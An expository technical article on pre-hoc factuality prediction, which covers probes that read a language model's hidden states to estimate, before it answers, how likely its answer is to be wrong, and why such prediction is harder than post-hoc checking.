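# Pre-hoc factuality prediction: judging whether a language model's answer will be true before it is generated

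## Judging before, during and after generation

Pre-hoc factuality prediction is the attempt to estimate, after a large language model has read a question but before it starts to answer, how likely its answer is to be wrong. The estimate usually comes from a small classifier that takes as input the numbers the model computes while reading the question. With a good estimate, a system could decline the question, look up the information or pass the question to a stronger model, without first writing a bad answer. Most research on factual errors instead examines answers that already exist. The limited evidence on pre-hoc prediction comes mostly from open models with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), answering short factual questions.

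### Hidden states, probes and scores

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every token's list using the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 4,096 numbers. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a prompt always gets the same answer. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, which can produce different answers to the same prompt.

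A hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so the last token of the prompt is the first whose hidden state can reflect the whole question. Pre-hoc methods therefore usually base their predictions on that state.

Researchers who train a classifier on hidden states mostly leave the model's own weights alone, in which case the model is frozen. Their word for the classifier is a probe. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

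$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

A linear probe for LLaMA-2-7B has 4,097 parameters to learn. *Grounding Probes* (2026) argues for this simple design because a linear probe recovers only what the hidden states already encode linearly, whereas a probe with several layers can compute the target itself. Many published classifiers have several layers. Their success shows that a classifier can compute factuality from the hidden states, but not that the model has already computed it.

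The meaning of "hallucination" has changed. According to *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024), the word first referred to text that was nonsensical or unfaithful to a source document, as when a summary adds a detail that the article lacks. It now commonly refers to arbitrary, nonfactual content. Work on pre-hoc prediction mostly follows the newer usage, in which a hallucination is a generated statement that is false about the world. Such a statement can still be faithful to its source, as when a summary repeats an error in the original article.

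In experiments, researchers judge truth by string matching: they take questions with known answers from a public collection, such as the large trivia set TriviaQA, and mark the model's reply correct if it contains the reference answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FacLens*, checked by hand 240 replies that their matching rule had accepted, and estimated that 97.0% of all their labels were right. The estimate assumes that every reply without a match was wrong, so a correct answer in an unexpected spelling would be counted as wrong.

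Wrong answers made up 72.2% of the same data, so a classifier that output "wrong" for every question would score 72% accuracy. This is why most papers report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got wrong has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen question it got right. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1, whatever the mix of right and wrong answers. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score doesn't change it. It therefore doesn't measure calibration, which means, for example, that about 30% of the questions with a predicted risk of 30% turn out wrong.

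### One question, three moments

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" as an example of an obscure question. The correct answer is Idaho. Suppose a model is about to answer "Texas".

After the last prompt token, a classifier has only the hidden states of the question. The model can already supply probabilities for its first token, but if that token is "The", they give little information about the answer. The classifier estimates the probability that whatever reply the model generates will be wrong. Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model to estimate the probability of being right instead, and it gave 18% for the rodeo question.

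As the model writes, a mid-generation classifier can score the hidden states of each new token. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a probe that gives every token a probability of belonging to a fabricated name, date or citation. In the rodeo example, the score should rise sharply at "Texas". They give a whole name or phrase the score of its highest-scoring token, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the final digits may be wrong. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87. It reached 0.90 when they also trained small add-on weights inside the model, which is then no longer strictly frozen. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers to one prompt differ in meaning, reached 0.71. Another language model with web search produced the labels for these figures,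 and a human annotator agreed with it on 84% of a sample of 50.

A classifier can also act during generation but before the answer, since models that reason in text may write for a while before stating one. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this on a model that runs its input through the same layers repeatedly. A probe read the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning and predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct. Among 412 replies that had not yet stated an answer, its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for simple surface features and 0.641 for a classifier that used the words of the prompt and those 48 tokens. Only 45 of the 412 were wrong, so these estimates are imprecise. Obeso and colleagues' probe marks names the model has already written, whereas this one predicts whether a later answer will be correct, which makes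 it more like a pre-hoc classifier that also reads the start of the reasoning.

Once the reply is complete, a post-hoc classifier can use the question, the sentence about Texas, the probability of each token in that sentence, and the hidden states for the whole text. It can also ignore the hidden states and compare the sentence with an encyclopaedia. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) tested how much hidden states improve on a strong baseline that combines the output-side information available at inference time. Adding them raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended generation and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The output-side information was already a good guide to correctness, which is a reason not to credit hidden states with too much when judging finished answers. The result also indicates how much an early judgement lacks, since none of the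 finished answer's output-side information exists yet.

The first and last moments are easy to compare within a single model. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) describes the standard procedure: run the prompt and the model's own answer through the model in one pass, and store the hidden states at the last prompt token and at the last answer token. The answer cannot leak backwards, because hidden states never draw on later tokens. Reading the earlier position tests for a sign that the model may be about to err, and reading the later one tests whether the completed answer carries a mark of its own quality. (The errors in that experiment were departures from a supplied passage, the older sense of hallucination, but the procedure is the same.)

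### No statement to judge

Pre-hoc prediction concerns how a particular model will perform on a particular prompt. Wang and colleagues define it as a function that takes a model $m$ and a question $q$ and outputs 1 if $m$ will generate a non-factual response to $q$ and 0 otherwise. A post-hoc classifier instead takes a question and an answer. People sometimes describe pre-hoc prediction as judging a statement's truth before the model generates it, which is convenient shorthand but literally wrong, because the function's inputs don't include an answer.

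"Idaho" is the correct answer to the rodeo question whichever model is asked, but the question's label is 0 for a model that answers correctly and 1 for a model that does not, so the label can change while the facts stay the same. When Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the predicted probability of success rose from 18% to 78%. They draw much the same distinction, writing that whether a proposed answer is correct is a question about the world, while whether a model can answer is really a question about the model. They also worry that a classifier might learn how hard a question is in general and nothing about the model at hand, a concern that has persisted in the field.

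Under greedy decoding, the prompt fixes the answer, so the classifier has a single outcome to predict. But it does not receive the answer itself, and unless the hidden state already holds that answer in some form, the classifier has nothing to check against the facts. Under sampling, the same prompt can yield right answers on some draws and wrong ones on others, so the classifier can at best predict the proportion of wrong answers, which is the model's hallucination risk on that prompt.

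Performance also differs from knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues give an example they credit to the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model is asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picks integers at random will be right about three times in four, and will be scored as though it mostly knew the answer. Refusals cause the opposite mismatch. Wang and colleagues define a reply as non-factual if it fails to convey the requested fact, so "I don't have information on that" counts as a failure even though it asserts nothing false. A classifier trained on such labels predicts non-answers as well as false answers.

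### P(True) and P(IK)

The division between the two tasks goes back to Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who named each task. They worked with language models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters.

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct, and measuring it requires no training. After the model answers a question, a second prompt shows it the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability the model puts on "true". With no worked examples in the prompt, the scores were close to 50% and meant little. With twenty examples they became reasonably calibrated, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better when the prompt also listed several of the model's other attempts at the question.

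P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is estimated without a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each training question and added the question to the training set once for each answer, labelled as known if the answer was right and unknown if it was wrong. They then attached an extra output to the model, read it at the last token of the question, and trained it on these labels. The training also adjusted all of the model's weights, so P(IK) as they built it is not a probe in the sense above. Their result shows that a language model can learn to forecast its own success, but it leaves open whether the hidden states of an untouched model already contain the forecast. Wang and colleagues add the practical objection that fine-tuning a whole model takes a lot of compute and can impair its ability to generalise.

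To measure how well the forecast carried over to new tasks, Kadavath and colleagues trained one 52-billion-parameter classifier on TriviaQA alone and another on four tasks together. They tested both on all four tasks and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that neither had seen. For these figures, they counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly in more than half of the samples.

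| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a story passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Transfer between tasks is uneven. Even the classifier trained only on trivia did better on arithmetic than on trivia, perhaps because hard arithmetic problems are easy to recognize from their text. On story passages, the same classifier did not do much better than chance. Its calibration transferred less well than its ranking. Its scores closely matched the frequency of correct answers on trivia, but they were mostly too low on other tasks and almost always too low on story passages. Training on four tasks corrected the underconfidence on story passages, but on the unseen mathematics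 problems it made the classifier overconfident instead.

Later authors have not always distinguished P(True) from P(IK). *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) describes the work of Kadavath and colleagues as a precursor that is not strictly pre-generation, because it conditions on a proposed answer. This is true of P(True), but P(IK) takes only the question as input. Its training target, the share of sampled answers that are correct, is also close to the one Miftakhova and Zaytsev propose.

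### SAPLMA

The other ancestor is post-hoc, and it did use a frozen model. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) tested whether a model's hidden states differ between true and false sentences. They collected 6,084 sentences on six topics, including cities, inventions and chemical elements. For five of the topics, they took a table of facts, wrote a true sentence from one row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made a false one by swapping in a value from another row (34 instead of 1). They fed each sentence to a model, recorded the hidden state at its final word, and trained a small neural network with three hidden layers to label the sentence true or false from this state. They named the method SAPLMA, for Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations.

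The classifier was always tested on a topic absent from its training, so facts it had learned about cities, for example, would not help it judge sentences about chemical elements. Averaged over the six topics, accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b, an older Meta model, and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B, compared with 50% for guessing. Prompting OPT-6.7b to label the sentences itself, with a few solved examples, gave about 54%.

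Those widely quoted figures are for sentences that the model read but had not written. Azaria and Mitchell also tested 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated itself, which three human judges had checked against the web. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. The classifier called about 70% of the sentences true, when just under half were. Using 30% of the sentences to set a higher threshold for "true" raised accuracy on the rest to between 65% and 71%. AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, was 0.66 to 0.76. The signal is real but much weaker than the paper's title suggests, and "lying" is a strong word for a statistical difference between two sets of vectors.

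A language model can write a sentence that its own hidden states then indicate is false. One reason Azaria and Mitchell offer is that the model generates one token at a time and cannot revise earlier tokens. In one of their examples, the model continues "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in" with "the republic of", which is plausible because the names of many African countries begin that way. But Tiztoutine is in Morocco, which is a kingdom, so the model can no longer finish the sentence correctly and writes "Niger". SAPLMA reads the hidden state after such a sentence is complete, whereas a pre-hoc classifier would have to flag the error before the first word is generated.

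### Names for the early judgement

Researchers have not settled on a shared vocabulary. "Pre-hoc" comes from *HALLUCANA* (Li, Dayanik and colleagues, 2024), which reads the last input token before generation begins and calls a check made during generation "ad-hoc". Wang and colleagues use "ante-hoc" for a check made before generation, and call the task non-factuality prediction to distinguish it from non-factuality detection in finished text. *FactCheckmate* (Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues, 2024) uses "preemptive", with "reactive" as its opposite, and its classifier may pool the hidden states of all the question's tokens. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) also uses "preemptive", but only for predicting errors on questions whose answers the model can otherwise produce. Miftakhova and Zaytsev use "pre-generation".

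The abbreviation TBG has two expansions. Kossen and colleagues introduced it for "token before generating", a position in the text, and paired it with SLT, the second last token, where the answer's content ends. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) expand it as "to-be-generated" in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*.

Either way, the label specifies only where the classifier reads, so classifiers with the same label can predict different things. Mrykhin and Malykh train on whether the answer is wrong. Kossen and colleagues train on semantic entropy, so their probe predicts whether repeated answers will disagree. Asked for the capital of France, a model that replies Paris three times scores low, and one that replies Naples, Rome and Berlin scores high. Disagreement often accompanies error, but as Wang and colleagues point out, a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

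## Why the prediction is harder before anything is written

For a model that samples its answers, the target of a pre-hoc classifier is the prompt's hallucination risk. Miftakhova and Zaytsev define it as the expected error over the model's own answer distribution:

$$p^*(x) = \sum_a p(a \mid x)\cdot \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is wrong}]$$

The prompt is $x$, and $a$ is one complete answer. The probability that the model writes exactly that answer is $p(a \mid x)$, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[a \text{ is wrong}]$ equals 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every answer the model could give, so it adds up the probabilities of the wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers the rodeo question with "Texas" 50% of the time, "Idaho" 30% of the time and "Wyoming" 20% of the time. Its risk is the combined probability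 of the two wrong answers, Texas and Wyoming, which is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so researchers estimate the risk from samples. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) estimate the expected success rate, which is one minus the risk. They drew 50 answers per question from their smaller models but only 5 from a 20-billion-parameter one, to save computation. With so few answers, a question with a true risk of 0.5 will get an estimate of 0.2 or 0.8 about three times in ten.

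The risk also depends on how the software picks tokens. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before sampling. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) points out that changing the temperature alters the expected hallucination rate without changing the model. In the rodeo example, a lower temperature moves probability from "Idaho" and "Wyoming" to "Texas", and the risk rises towards 1. If "Idaho" had been the most probable answer, lowering the temperature would have reduced the risk. Miftakhova and Zaytsev estimate risk at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and they acknowledge that they have not tested their classifiers on a model at a different temperature.

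### A ceiling set by chance

Even a classifier that output the exact risk for every prompt would make errors, because sampling is random. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) notes in a footnote that at any temperature above zero, the correctness label is partly random, so no classifier can predict it perfectly. Suppose a model answers prompts A, B and C correctly with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A perfect pre-hoc predictor would output risks of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but any single answer to these prompts could still be right or wrong.

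The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the true risk is $p$ and the prediction is $q$, the expected squared difference is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The last term disappears when $q = p$, but the predictor cannot remove the rest. Prompts A and C each leave 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and prompt B leaves 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The mean is 0.43 / 3, or about 0.143. For comparison, a predictor that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25.

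AUROC compares pairs of prompts. *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (2025) expresses it in terms of the true probabilities. Each pair's weight is the probability that one prompt yields a wrong answer multiplied by the probability that the other yields a right one. AUROC is the share of the total weight that belongs to pairs the scores put in the correct order, with ties counting half.

| | Right answer to A | Right answer to B | Right answer to C |
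|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to A (score 0.1) | 0.09, tie | 0.05, wrong order | 0.01, wrong order |
| Wrong answer to B (score 0.5) | 0.45, correct order | 0.25, tie | 0.05, wrong order |
| Wrong answer to C (score 0.9) | 0.81, correct order | 0.45, correct order | 0.09, tie |

The pairs in the correct order add up to 1.71, the ties to 0.43 and the whole table to 2.25. Ties count half, so the AUROC is (1.71 + 0.215) / 2.25, or about 0.86. No other score computed from the prompt can beat this, because *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* proves that ordering cases by their true probability gives the best possible ROC curve. Hidden states don't help either, because the model computes them from the prompt before the random draw.

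This ceiling doesn't apply to a post-hoc judge, because the judge sees the answer after it has been sampled. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats correctness as a fixed function of the question and the response, so once both are known, correctness is no longer random. A perfect judge gives 1 to every wrong answer and 0 to every right one, for a Brier score of 0 and an AUROC of 1. If the model answers prompt B twice, once correctly and once incorrectly, the pre-hoc predictor has to give both answers 0.5, while the judge gives them different scores.

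The best possible score depends on how the risks are distributed. A medical simulation, *Risk prediction for individual patients*, calculated both scores for several distributions. With risks spread evenly from 0 to 1, AUROC was 0.83 and the Brier score was 0.17. AUROC rose to 0.93 when most risks were near 0 or 1, and fell to 0.72 when they were all between 0.25 and 0.75. An AUROC of 0.72 can therefore come from a mediocre classifier or from a perfect one when outcomes depend largely on chance, so results from two question sets are hard to compare without some idea of the risks in each.

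The highest possible score also depends on the label. Kadavath and colleagues tested P(IK) using majority-of-samples labels, which remove the luck of a single draw. With such labels, a perfect predictor of risk would score 1 on the three prompts, so their 0.987 on arithmetic doesn't contradict the ceiling of 0.86 for single-draw labels.

Grading errors lower the highest score that either a pre-hoc or a post-hoc predictor can be measured to reach. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) lists imperfect graders as one source of unpredictability that a better predictor cannot remove. If half the answers are wrong and the grader flips 3% of the labels at random, a flawless post-hoc judge would have a measured AUROC of 0.97.

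### No particular claim to check

Even without any element of chance, not having the answer would make prediction harder. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines validity on pairs of a prompt and a response, so each prompt has a set of valid responses and a set of erroneous ones. A post-hoc classifier receives one pair and decides which set the response belongs to. If the response is "Texas", an encyclopaedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame is enough to check it.

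That article helps a pre-hoc classifier much less, because it shows that Idaho is correct but not whether the model will write "Idaho". Even with a complete list of the model's likely answers, the classifier would still need to separate the true ones from the false. The risk formula multiplies these two quantities, $p(a \mid x)$ and the indicator, and a pre-hoc classifier has to estimate the result without knowing either.

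Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, see an advantage in withholding the question and answer from the classifier, because they want to measure how far a model's internal state reflects what it knows. A classifier that also receives the question and answer can succeed by something closer to reading comprehension. The extra input interferes with that measurement, but it is a large part of why post-hoc checking works for catching errors.

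An answer can still be hard to check once it is written. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size told right answers from wrong ones more easily when a smaller model had written them. They suggest that a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers. The weights that make a model likely to answer "Texas" also tend to make it judge "Texas" true afterwards. A written claim helps a post-hoc judge most when the judge can compare the claim with something outside the model.

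### One number for a long answer

An answer of one or two words can be judged right or wrong, but Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) argue in *FActScore* that a binary judgement is inadequate for long answers, such as biographies, because they often mix supported and unsupported information. They split each answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and compute the percentage that a reliable source supports.

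The risk formula can treat an answer with many facts strictly or leniently. The strict version counts the whole answer as wrong if any fact is false, so the risk rises with length. If each fact independently has a 0.05 probability of being false, an answer with twenty facts contains at least one error with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 0.64. With sixty facts, the probability is about 0.95. Nearly every long answer then has a high risk, and the risks differ too little for the classifier to rank prompts well. The lenient version replaces the indicator with the share of facts in the answer that are false. This share still varies usefully between prompts, but a predicted share of 0.1 doesn't show which facts are wrong, or whether the error is in a middle name or a cause of death.

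One answer can also contain different kinds of error. *DECK* (2026), which classifies hallucinations by how consistent and how confident they are, gives the example of a biography that repeats a common misconception alongside invented dates. If the model wrote the biography again, it would probably repeat the misconception but change the dates. A single score has to reflect both kinds of error. Measuring the risk of each claim for use as a training target is also hard, because it requires matching claims across samples that reorder or paraphrase them, which *DECK* lists as an unsolved problem.

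Post-hoc methods provide some evidence that coarser judgements are harder. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compared ways of scoring single claims and whole sentences, in answers with about five claims per sentence. The best AUROCs were considerably lower for sentences than for claims. A pre-hoc score covers the entire answer, which is coarser still, but the difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate. Kossen and colleagues found that probes on the last prompt token could still predict semantic entropy well for longer answers from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. However, the misconception in the biography would not cause the disagreement between sampled answers that such a probe predicts.

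### When greedy decoding fixes the answer

With greedy decoding, the outcome is fixed at 0 or 1 before the model writes anything, so the ceiling of 0.86 no longer applies. This may not hold exactly for every model, since *General Scales* lists the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network, as a source of inherent randomness. Running the model and checking its answer would predict the outcome perfectly, but pre-hoc prediction is meant to avoid running the model. The difficulty is finding that fixed outcome with much less computation.

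Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a way to state this precisely. In standard information theory, processing data never adds information about anything else. An encrypted message carries as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A real eavesdropper learns almost nothing from the encrypted version. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a restricted family of predictors $V$, such as all linear ones:

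$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

$H_V(Y)$ is the lowest average loss that the predictor family $V$ can reach when predicting the outcome $Y$ without seeing the data $X$, and $H_V(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest it can reach when it sees $X$. The difference is the information about $Y$ that the family can use from $X$. By this definition, decrypting data creates usable information.

Under greedy decoding, the prompt contains all the information that a predictor with unlimited computing power would need to tell whether this model's answer will be wrong. A linear probe may be able to use only a fraction of that information. Generating tokens makes more of it usable by the probe, much as decrypting a message makes it readable to an eavesdropper with limited computing power. Miftakhova and Zaytsev write that some uncertainty cannot be resolved without the generated answer. This is strictly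 true of sampling, but under greedy decoding it is true only for predictors with limited computation.

The greedy outcome can also differ sharply from the risk. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.02 and each of 98 wrong answers with probability 0.01. The most probable answer is right, so the greedy label is 0, but the risk is 0.98. The opposite happens when the most probable answer is wrong but nearly all the remaining probability lies on differently worded correct answers. Miftakhova and Zaytsev describe both as limiting cases and don't report how often real prompts come close to them. They give the mismatch as a reason to train on the sampled error rate. They assume that the greedy answer is the most probable complete answer, but choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't guarantee this.

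Lugoloobi and colleagues report that, on mathematics questions, the correctness of a greedy answer is generally easier to predict than that of a majority vote over five samples. This might be expected, since greedy decoding involves no random sampling. However, their results for linear probes are mixed. AUROC was 0.84 for greedy answers and 0.76 for the vote with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but 0.79 and 0.80 with the 7-billion-parameter version, and 0.68 and 0.85 with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of randomness, because a vote averages some of it away.

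### What one vector may leave out

A typical probe reads only one of the hidden states the model has computed by the end of the prompt, while the model can draw on every prompt token at every layer as it writes. For a twelve-token question, LLaMA-2-7B has 384 of these hidden states. The choice of layer also matters. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes on early layers did poorly and that performance levelled off around the middle of the network. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, found that the best layer depended on which property of the coming answer was being predicted. Length was easiest to predict from the middle layers, and the animal that would appear in a story from later ones.

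A harder problem is that the model hasn't yet done some of the computation behind its answer. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes that later tokens depend on the tokens already generated as well as on the prompt. The computation before the first output token was informative mainly about the next few tokens on text from an artificial grammar, but about tokens much further ahead on path-finding problems. How much a hidden state can reveal in advance therefore seems to depend on what the task requires.

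*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) gives two explanations of such look-ahead. In pre-caching, the model computes something now because it will be useful for a later token. In the "breadcrumbs" account, the features that help with the next token also happen to help with later ones. The small model GPT-2 showed little pre-caching, and larger models showed more. Later results on Gemma 2, Google's open model, favoured the breadcrumbs account. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained linear maps from a hidden state to tokens up to five places ahead, and the maps relied less on pre-cached features than on those useful for the immediate next token. If breadcrumbs explain most look-ahead, a reply that begins with "The" is hard for a pre-hoc probe to judge, because choosing "The" takes very little of the information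 needed to choose between Idaho and Texas a few tokens later.

Rhyming verse offers a more direct test of planning, because a writer who plans chooses the rhyme before starting the line. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), earlier work had found clear signs of such planning in Anthropic's Claude, but the small Gemma-2-2B completed the same task by improvising. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked for a planned rhyme at the line break in several open models. Across 8,640 composed lines, interventions at that point had no effect on the target rhyme. The paper describes the earlier finding as "not recovered" rather than refuted, because the original model was much larger and a plan could take a form that the paper's tools don't detect. Still, if a model chooses a word only when it reaches that position, a probe can't find the choice in an earlier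 hidden state.

Prediction may still be useful, because a pre-hoc classifier needs only information that a probe can detect, whether or not the model goes on to use it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) draws this distinction. For example, a sign that the topic is unfamiliar to the model could predict an error without any trace of the particular wrong answer. In models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Dong and colleagues used the prompt's hidden states to predict, better than chance, whether greedy answers would be correct. When they applied their probes at successive points in the answer, accuracy began high, fell in the middle and rose again near the end, so usable information may not grow steadily with every token. However, they reused probes they had already trained, so some of the dip may come from applying them at positions unlike those in training.

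A linear probe's poor performance does not prove that the information is absent from the hidden state. *Future Lens* (2023) tried to recover later tokens from a single hidden state and recovered more with a specially trained prompt than with a linear map.

### Why the best post-hoc classifier cannot be worse

A short argument shows that, at their best, post-hoc classifiers are at least as good as pre-hoc ones. Mrykhin and Malykh write both kinds as a function of the question and the answer, which makes the argument easy to follow. Take any pre-hoc classifier $f(x)$ and define a post-hoc classifier $g(x,a) = f(x)$, which receives the answer and ignores it. The two always make the same prediction, so they have the same error. The best post-hoc classifier does at least as well as this one, whichever $f$ we started from. With $L$ for the prediction error, $y$ for the outcome and $\mathbb{E}$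 for the average over prompts and answers,

$$\min_g\, \mathbb{E}\,[L(g(x,a),\,y)] \;\le\; \min_f\, \mathbb{E}\,[L(f(x),\,y)]$$

This argument requires that a predictor be free to disregard an input, a property Xu and colleagues call "optional ignorance." A linear probe can do this by setting the weights on the answer's features to zero. The argument also assumes that the post-hoc classifier receives everything the pre-hoc one does, including any hidden states from the prompt. Even under these conditions, the post-hoc classifier may do no better. A confidence score computed from a finished answer can still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, and *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation* shows that this happens whenever the score carries little information about correctness.

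The guarantee covers the best classifier in a family, but training may not find that classifier. Xu and colleagues bound the gap between the usable information measured on a sample and its true value. The bound grows with the flexibility of the family and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. Adding the answer's features to a probe makes it more flexible. A probe for LLaMA-2-7B that reads one hidden state from the prompt and one from the answer has 8,193 parameters to learn, compared with 4,097 for a probe that reads only the prompt. With a few thousand labelled questions, the larger probe may fit chance patterns in the training set that the smaller one would have missed.

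Miftakhova and Zaytsev report such a reversal. They tested probes on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and paired each query with a passage containing the answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, the best pre-hoc probe reached an AUROC of 0.815 and the best post-hoc probe reached 0.773, with 6,000 training questions each. For the other four models, the post-hoc probe did slightly better. Overfitting may explain the exception, but the guarantee did not apply to this pair in any case. The post-hoc probe used only the hidden states of the answer's tokens and had no direct access to those of the prompt, so it could not have reproduced the pre-hoc probe's predictions even with unlimited data.

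## What a model's hidden state holds before the first word

Pre-hoc prediction is possible because much of a language model's recall of a fact happens while it reads the question. By the last prompt token, the hidden states can reflect how much the model has learned about the person or thing the question is about, and sometimes they already contain the answer. It is much less certain that they also indicate whether the answer is true.

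### How a model recalls a fact

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how two older models recall facts, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. The experiments used about 1,200 unfinished sentences per model, all of which the model completed correctly. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation, and Apple is the attribute the model has to find.

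Each layer updates a token's hidden state by adding two terms to it:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is $x_i^{\ell}$. The attention term $a_i^{\ell}$ brings in information from that token and the ones before it. The term $m_i^{\ell}$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token at a time. Information about Beats Music can therefore reach the word "by" only through attention.

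In the early layers, the MLPs add related information to the hidden state of the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues observed this by converting hidden states into scores for every token in the vocabulary, using the same calculation that turns the final hidden state into next-token predictions. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of a subject's top 50 tokens were also distinctive words in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

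From the middle layers on, attention carries this information to the last token. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the subject in these layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the sentence, which expresses the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The last token therefore receives the relation first and the subject afterwards.

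In the upper layers, attention extracts the one attribute that fits the relation. For 68.2% of GPT-2's sentences, the top token of the attention term in at least one layer was the model's final answer. That answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention was selecting it rather than just copying whatever was most prominent. A single attention step can both carry information and extract the attribute, so the two processes overlap.

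A probe could therefore read the subject's last token, where the enrichment happens, or the last prompt token, where the attribute arrives. If the answer immediately follows the prompt, as in these sentences, the last prompt token may already contain it. If other words come first, the model might extract the answer later, but the enriched subject is available either way. If the training data contained little about a subject, the model should have less information to add at the subject's last token, and a probe might detect this. Geva and colleagues studied only correct completions, so their results don't show whether wrong answers arise in the same way.

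### Estimating knowledge from a name

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, built KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of Entities), a probe on the enriched subject. Instead of a question, the model reads a sentence such as "This document describes Napoleon". KEEN takes the hidden states of the name's last token from three neighbouring layers about three-quarters of the way up the network, rescales and averages them, and uses a linear probe to turn the result into a score.

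One version of KEEN predicts the share of questions about an entity the model will answer correctly. Gottesman and Geva collected 3,472 entities, with an average of 5.3 questions each, and tested the probe on entities absent from its training data. Another version predicts FActScore, the share of supported facts in a biography the model writes. For George Washington, Pythia-12B had a question-answering accuracy of 0.67 and a FActScore of 0.74.

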